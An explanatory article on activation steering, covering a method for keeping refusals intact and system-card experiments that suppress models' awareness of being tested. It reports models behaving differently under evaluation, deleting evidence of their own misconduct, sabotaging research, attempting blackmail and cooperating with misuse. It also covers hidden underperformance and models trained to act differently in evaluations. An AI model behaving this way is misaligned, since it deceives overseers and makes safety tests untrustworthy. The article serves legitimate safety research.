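Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to remove. For each steering vector they train a unit vector b and replace v with v − (b·v)b. They choose b by solving

minimise L_safety(b), subject to L_effect(b) ≤ ε and L_false(b) ≤ 0.

The three quantities measure the following:

- L_safety is the loss of refusal on harmful requests, measured by how much less likely the steered model is than the unsteered one to produce words typical of refusals, such as "cannot".
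- L_effect is the difference between the outputs of the edited and the original steering vector on prompts that bring out the intended trait. The number ε is the largest difference the researchers allow.
- L_false is the increase in refusal words on harmless requests. Its limit is zero.

During training, each limit has a penalty whose weight rises while the solution breaks the limit and falls once the limit is met. The method doesn't require retraining the model. It isn't guaranteed to find the best direction, but in practice the solutions came close to meeting both limits.

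The tests covered three models, three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven conditions. The conditions were plain harmful requests and six standard stress tests, three of which were not used in training. The table shows the average rate of harmful compliance, with the worst case in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
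| Original steering vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the known refusal direction undid only 1.4 of the 10.5 points that steering had added to the harmful compliance rate in Qwen2.5 7B, but almost half of the increase in Qwen2.5 14B. Removing the learned direction brought all three models close to their unsteered rates or below them. It also worked on the unfamiliar stress tests. Averaged over the three traits, harmful compliance was never more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate at any steering strength tested.

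The edited vectors mostly kept their intended effects, averaging 105% of the original effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B. False refusals barely changed on ordinary instructions, but on harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, they rose to at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

### Separable and entangled

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a steering vector that damages safety can be separated from the part that produces the intended effect. But they also call the two parts "tightly entangled", which seems to contradict that conclusion.

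An experiment with the corrigibility vector in Llama shows how both can be true. The researchers removed one or both limits and measured the changes from the unsteered model. Changes in harmful compliance and false refusals are in percentage points, and the trait score runs from 0 to 10.

| Version | Harmful compliance | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
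| Both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Removing any one of many directions would restore refusal, but a search based only on safety picks one whose removal also stops the steering vector from working or makes the model refuse harmless requests. The two effects are entangled in this way, but they can be separated because at least one direction avoids both problems. Finding it requires measuring everything that should stay the same.

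Removing one direction was also enough. With the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered harmful compliance slightly further but more than halved the trait's effect. Removing four or eight improved safety no more than removing one. This is compatible with refusal having several dimensions, since a single steering vector needn't overlap with each of them in a different way.

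Removing a direction from a steering vector can increase refusal beyond the unsteered level, rather than only removing a harmful component. Suppose a vector is (3, −1), where the first number is its effect on the trait and the second is its effect on refusal. Removing the refusal axis leaves (3, 0). But removing the slightly tilted direction (−0.28, 0.96) leaves about (2.5, 0.73), which strengthens refusal while keeping most of the trait. Training rewards this because L_safety keeps falling when the steered model refuses more than the unsteered one. This may be why harmful compliance in the Qwen models fell below the unsteered rate.

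Even this can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen2.5 7B, the edited vectors reduced harmful compliance in five of the seven conditions whether the researchers added or subtracted them. If a vector contained a fixed amount of refusal, subtracting it would have the opposite effect from adding it. The model's response must therefore be partly non-linear.

These results are encouraging for developers who want to steer a model without weakening its refusals. But the method protects only what its three measures cover, so it doesn't make a vector safe in general. For example, it could leave a vector unchanged even if that vector made the model less honest.

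### Steering against awareness of being tested

Developers also use steering to check their own safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Recognising the test is called evaluation awareness, and it is verbalised when the model writes that the situation looks like a test.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never did so, but more than 80% of the time it said that it might be in a test.

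The researchers therefore subtracted vectors that they thought might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four were differences between the activations on two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Subtracting any of these vectors made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also led to misaligned actions, in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, though the rate for most vectors was 1–5% or zero. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features of the same length as the other SAE features. This reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and never led to a misaligned action.

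The effect depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, or one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, it stayed at zero. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, some vectors made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it didn't pursue harmful goals unprompted.

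In the card, Anthropic also describes a possible side effect of steering. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the written reasoning that usually accompanies misaligned actions in these tests. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action, or may have degraded its reasoning.

### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 with somewhat different vectors and tests. The researchers steered at the middle layer, with vectors scaled to a quarter of the average activation length, roughly the highest strength that didn't produce garbled or strange text.

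In the automated audits, subtracting awareness vectors modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but subtracting random features also increased it, though by less. The company concluded that some of the effect came merely from pushing the model into unusual states. In another test, the rate of attempted blackmail rose slightly with some awareness vectors but not with random ones. Two related tests showed no change.

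In tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deceiving users, several awareness vectors made the model behave worse and some made it behave better. Random vectors sometimes caused changes of similar size. The company therefore judged that evaluation awareness was unlikely to affect these results severely.

The same card describes a steering test for hidden ability. A model might do badly on biology questions because it recognises a test of dangerous knowledge or is inclined to refuse. Subtracting the vectors for awareness and refusal did not significantly change the model's scores. This is some evidence against hidden ability, though it is no more conclusive than other null results from steering.

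Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering against evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. One interpretation in the card is that the model may help with misuse more often in deployment than the tests suggest. Another is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in deployment.

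*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by the GitHub user hugobowne, describes a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Steering increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less often than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model doesn't always put into words. In its review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

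### What a change in behaviour can prove

Subtracting a vector for awareness of being tested could make a model misbehave even if it had never behaved differently in tests than elsewhere, because the vector might also represent caution, suspicion or the recognition of harm. Misbehavior after the subtraction therefore doesn't show that the model had behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

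Testing random vectors doesn't rule this out. These tests show how much disturbance alone can change the model's behavior, but a random feature is unlikely to encode much caution. The control for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also incomplete because the researchers matched the random features in length to the SAE features, but not to the four vectors made from pairs of prompts.

The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledges that its vectors might combine evaluation awareness with a representation of ethical behaviour. It calls this less likely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the SAE features don't seem to represent it. The trait vectors weaken this argument, since a vector for coordinating with other AIs changed refusal despite having no obvious connection to it. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" is an even clearer risk, because a less suspicious model may overlook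 both tests and fraud.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are weak evidence that this happens. The model showed no significant verbalised awareness of being tested in the deception and sycophancy tests, but subtracting awareness vectors still changed its behaviour. It may have been aware of the tests without saying so, or the vectors may have changed something else.

The names of steering vectors can mislead in the newest models too. *Section 4b*, hugobowne's notes on another part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered runs, readings for positive emotions were also higher just before destructive actions. This evidence matters because it doesn't depend on putting the model into an artificial state.

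Anthropic ran a comparable check on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 1,000 unsteered responses. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four awareness features predicted good behavior only weakly, though better than chance. This suggests that whatever the features represent plays a small but real role. It doesn't show whether they represent awareness of tests or a more general suspicion.

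The rate of misbehaviour under steering is also a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The 8–9% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the highest result from 14 vectors, and the researchers chose the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible without breaking the model. A low rate may mean that steering failed to remove the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz notes that steering made Claude Opus 4.6 write less about being tested but, depending on the measure, had little effect on its unspoken awareness.

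Researchers could narrow down the explanations by measuring how much each awareness vector overlaps with refusal directions, or by using constraints like those of Li and Kasneci to remove the vector's effect on refusal before the test. If misbehaviour still increased after that, a loss of refusal would be a less likely cause. They could also apply the same vectors to real requests that the model has no reason to think are tests, where losing evaluation awareness should not change its behaviour.

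A third approach is to practise on models whose behaviour researchers already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations. Researchers can then check steering directly. It should make such a model behave in an evaluation as it does outside one, and it should not change a model that already behaves the same in both.
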